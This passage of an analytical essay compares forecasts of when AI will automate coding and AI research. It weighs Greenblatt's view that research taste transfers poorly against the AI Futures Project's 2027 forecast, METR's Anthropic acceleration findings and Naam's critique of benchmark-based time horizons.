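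These are one researcher's impressions, and others can't repeat his tests because he didn't name the software tasks. But Chen and colleagues' agents, which had a score to improve, did much better than Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which had none, and that difference is consistent with his impressions.

### Why weak transfer can go with a shorter forecast

Despite his view of taste, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In a footnote, he gave 30% to "parity", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. He gave perhaps 26% to full automation, the point at which losing the human researchers would slow research by only about 5%. His median date for parity was early 2031, and he warned that his estimates were unstable.

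Part of the explanation is that some AI research is easy to check. A model can write a faster version of an experiment and compare its output with a slow version known to be correct. It can also build internal tools from a clear specification, or improve prompts and agent software against a benchmark that costs little to run. This work is code, so it doesn't require skill at mathematics or code to carry over to essays.

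However, Greenblatt thinks most AI research falls outside this class. It needs expensive experiments, or judgment to choose them and interpret the results. Suppose checkable work takes up a share $s$ of the time in a research project, and AI makes that part instantaneous. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

If $s$ is 30%, the project goes about 1.4 times as fast, and if it is 50%, twice as fast. The remaining work then limits the speed, however good AI becomes at the checkable part. This assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but companies could raise $s$ by choosing projects that suit AI, such as running many small experiments.

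A second reason is that ordinary research may not need much taste. Greenblatt thinks a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could speed it up considerably. People would supply the ideas, and AI would carry out months of work on each. Moderate improvements in taste might be enough for this.

Fully automating AI research is harder, because AI would have to use scarce computing power at least as well as the best human researchers. Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years away from having the necessary research judgment at the current rate of progress. But AI could gain that judgment from pretraining, without any transfer from RL, and he expected unusually fast progress in pretraining during 2026. Companies could also train AI directly on research judgment. A forecaster who thinks judgment transfers poorly between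 fields can therefore still predict full automation, but has to explain how AI would acquire good judgment in AI research.

The rest of his change of mind came from general evidence. Several models had exceeded his expectations, and progress on easily checked software seemed to be accelerating as models got better at recovering from mistakes. He took this as a sign that progress could accelerate similarly elsewhere.

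### Whether the tasks only divide easily

One reader of the post offered another explanation for the long time horizons. Many of these projects split into small pieces, so a large team could complete them even if each person worked for only a few days and knew little about the rest of the project. To copy an existing program, for example, someone can pick a failing test, see how the original behaves, fix the mismatch and leave. People searching for security flaws can each look in a different place. The reader proposed measuring the horizon by how long each member of such a team would need to stay. By this measure, the horizon on Greenblatt's tasks might be a few days or a week instead of months or years.

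Such a team would also write code that is hard to maintain and has many mistakes in whatever the tests don't cover, and AI produces roughly that kind of code. The reader concluded that the long-horizon results came mainly from how easily the tasks divide and only partly from RL on similar tasks. If that is right, building more RL environments wouldn't produce equally impressive results on work that is hard to divide, such as developing a theory or writing a novel.

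Greenblatt broadly agreed, and added that he had been thinking of AI budgets between 1% and 100% of what people would cost, which rules out an unlimited team. He also pointed out that a one-week horizon means more under the new definition, because an AI that could do anything a relay of people working one week each could do might speed up AI research a lot. Models may also become unusually good at relay work, since they can read another worker's notes very quickly.

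The reader's forecast was two to four years until AI strictly outperforms people on virtual projects, not much longer than Greenblatt's. The disagreement affects what that period would look like more than how long it would last. If success depends on dividing the work, AI would stay closer to the fields it has trained on, and people would have to stay closely involved for longer.

Another reader questioned how much speeding up research would help, because current AI may mostly accelerate discoveries already within reach at a given level of computing power. In that case, an advance due in 2029 might come in 2028, but one due in 2035 would come in 2034 at the earliest.

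### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, then moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gave slightly earlier dates again.

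A much larger change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck ahead, though people were still directing the research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

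Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Once it exists, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

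One of their methods extends the recent rate of AI progress and estimates that AI will have enough research taste in July or September 2027. Greenblatt, by contrast, thought in April that taste was improving much more slowly than other abilities. The evidence for fast progress in taste is also limited. In August, the AI Futures Project raised some of its estimates after an evaluation by P-Zero Research, whose preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts. But that evaluation used research tasks with verifiable results, so it can't show whether a model has good taste when no result is available to check.

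METR's finding has a similar limit, since it measures progress by benchmark scores. It is good evidence that AI can speed up AI research while people supply much of the judgment, as Greenblatt's argument predicted, but weaker evidence that AI can replace that judgment. Anthropic also redacted most of the data METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much" and notes that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also wants far more concrete evidence. Cotra nevertheless writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat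 below 50%.

The strongest opposing data come from work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark-based forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam attributes the gap to the choice of benchmark tasks, which favours work that a program can mark as a success or failure.

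Much of that difference may come from how each source measures time. METR times skilled programmers who are new to a task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If experts are ten times faster, the remaining gap is about three- to fourfold. In April, Greenblatt had estimated a two- to threefold gap between METR's tasks and typical tasks inside AI companies, so his estimate and Naam's are closer than they first appear. But they disagree about how the gap is changing. Greenblatt didn't think it was growing rapidly, whereas Naam finds that OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

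Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that doesn't rule out other inputs, such as more staff or more computing power for experiments.

### Which forecasts depend on transfer

The main positions make different assumptions and often predict different things:

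| Who | Date | Assumption about transfer or judgment | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | 2025 | Strong enough that small training sets will do for many fields | Rapid progress continues if either grading or transfer goes well |
| Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil | 2025 | Becomes strong after training in thousands of environments | Flexible models that are excellent at programming but not necessarily at management |
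| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Models learn to verify subjective work | AI surpasses people at all tasks during 2027 |
| Lifland and Jurkovic | April 2025 | Moving from clear feedback to vague instructions takes 6 or 3 months | Superhuman coder in 2030 or 2028 |
| FutureSearch | April 2025 | The same step takes about 18 months | Superhuman coder in 2033 |
| Lambert, in Interconnects | 2025 | Training on slow, rarely rewarded tasks may not work | Steady gains from current methods, no date for more |
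| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | April 2026 | Taste transfers poorly between fields | About 26% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Research taste keeps pace with overall progress | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |
| Naam | November 2026 | Benchmark gains carry over weakly to messy work | Much slower progress on real tasks than benchmarks imply |

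Forecasts that AI will automate all white-collar work depend most on transfer. To automate law, management and teaching by 2028, AI would need judgment in each field. If RL gains spread widely, or if models become good judges of subjective work, developers could achieve this without building environments for every occupation. Otherwise, they would have to train models on one field after another, and in many fields results are slow to appear or disputed. The original *AI 2027* faces the same risk in its later stages, but much less in the stage where AI masters programming.

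Forecasts of automated coding would change less. In Lifland's 2025 estimates, the seven gaps add up to about 43 months. If skills transferred perfectly from tested projects to vague ones, the total would fall to about 37 months. With FutureSearch's figure for that gap, it would rise to 55. The difference in calendar time would be smaller because Lifland expects progress to speed up. But his range for the gap between tested and vague projects extends to 45 months, which would nearly double the total.

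Forecasts of automated AI research are in between. Automating AI research requires good judgment, but only in a field where companies can train that judgment directly, run many of the experiments themselves and benefit from every improvement in pretraining. Strong transfer would make Greenblatt's 26% too low, but evidence of weak transfer would hardly change it, since he already assumes transfer is weak. The November forecast for a superhuman researcher is more sensitive to such evidence because it assumes taste will improve as fast as everything else. If taste on unverifiable questions is improving two or three times more slowly, as Greenblatt's account of pretraining suggests, 2027 is probably too early.

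Neither Josh You's estimate of when RL compute growth would slow nor Greenblatt's forecast for easily checked software tasks depends on transfer. Greenblatt expected the 50% time horizon on those tasks to reach years or decades by the end of 2026. Even if that proves correct, it would be little evidence about whether models can choose a good research question.
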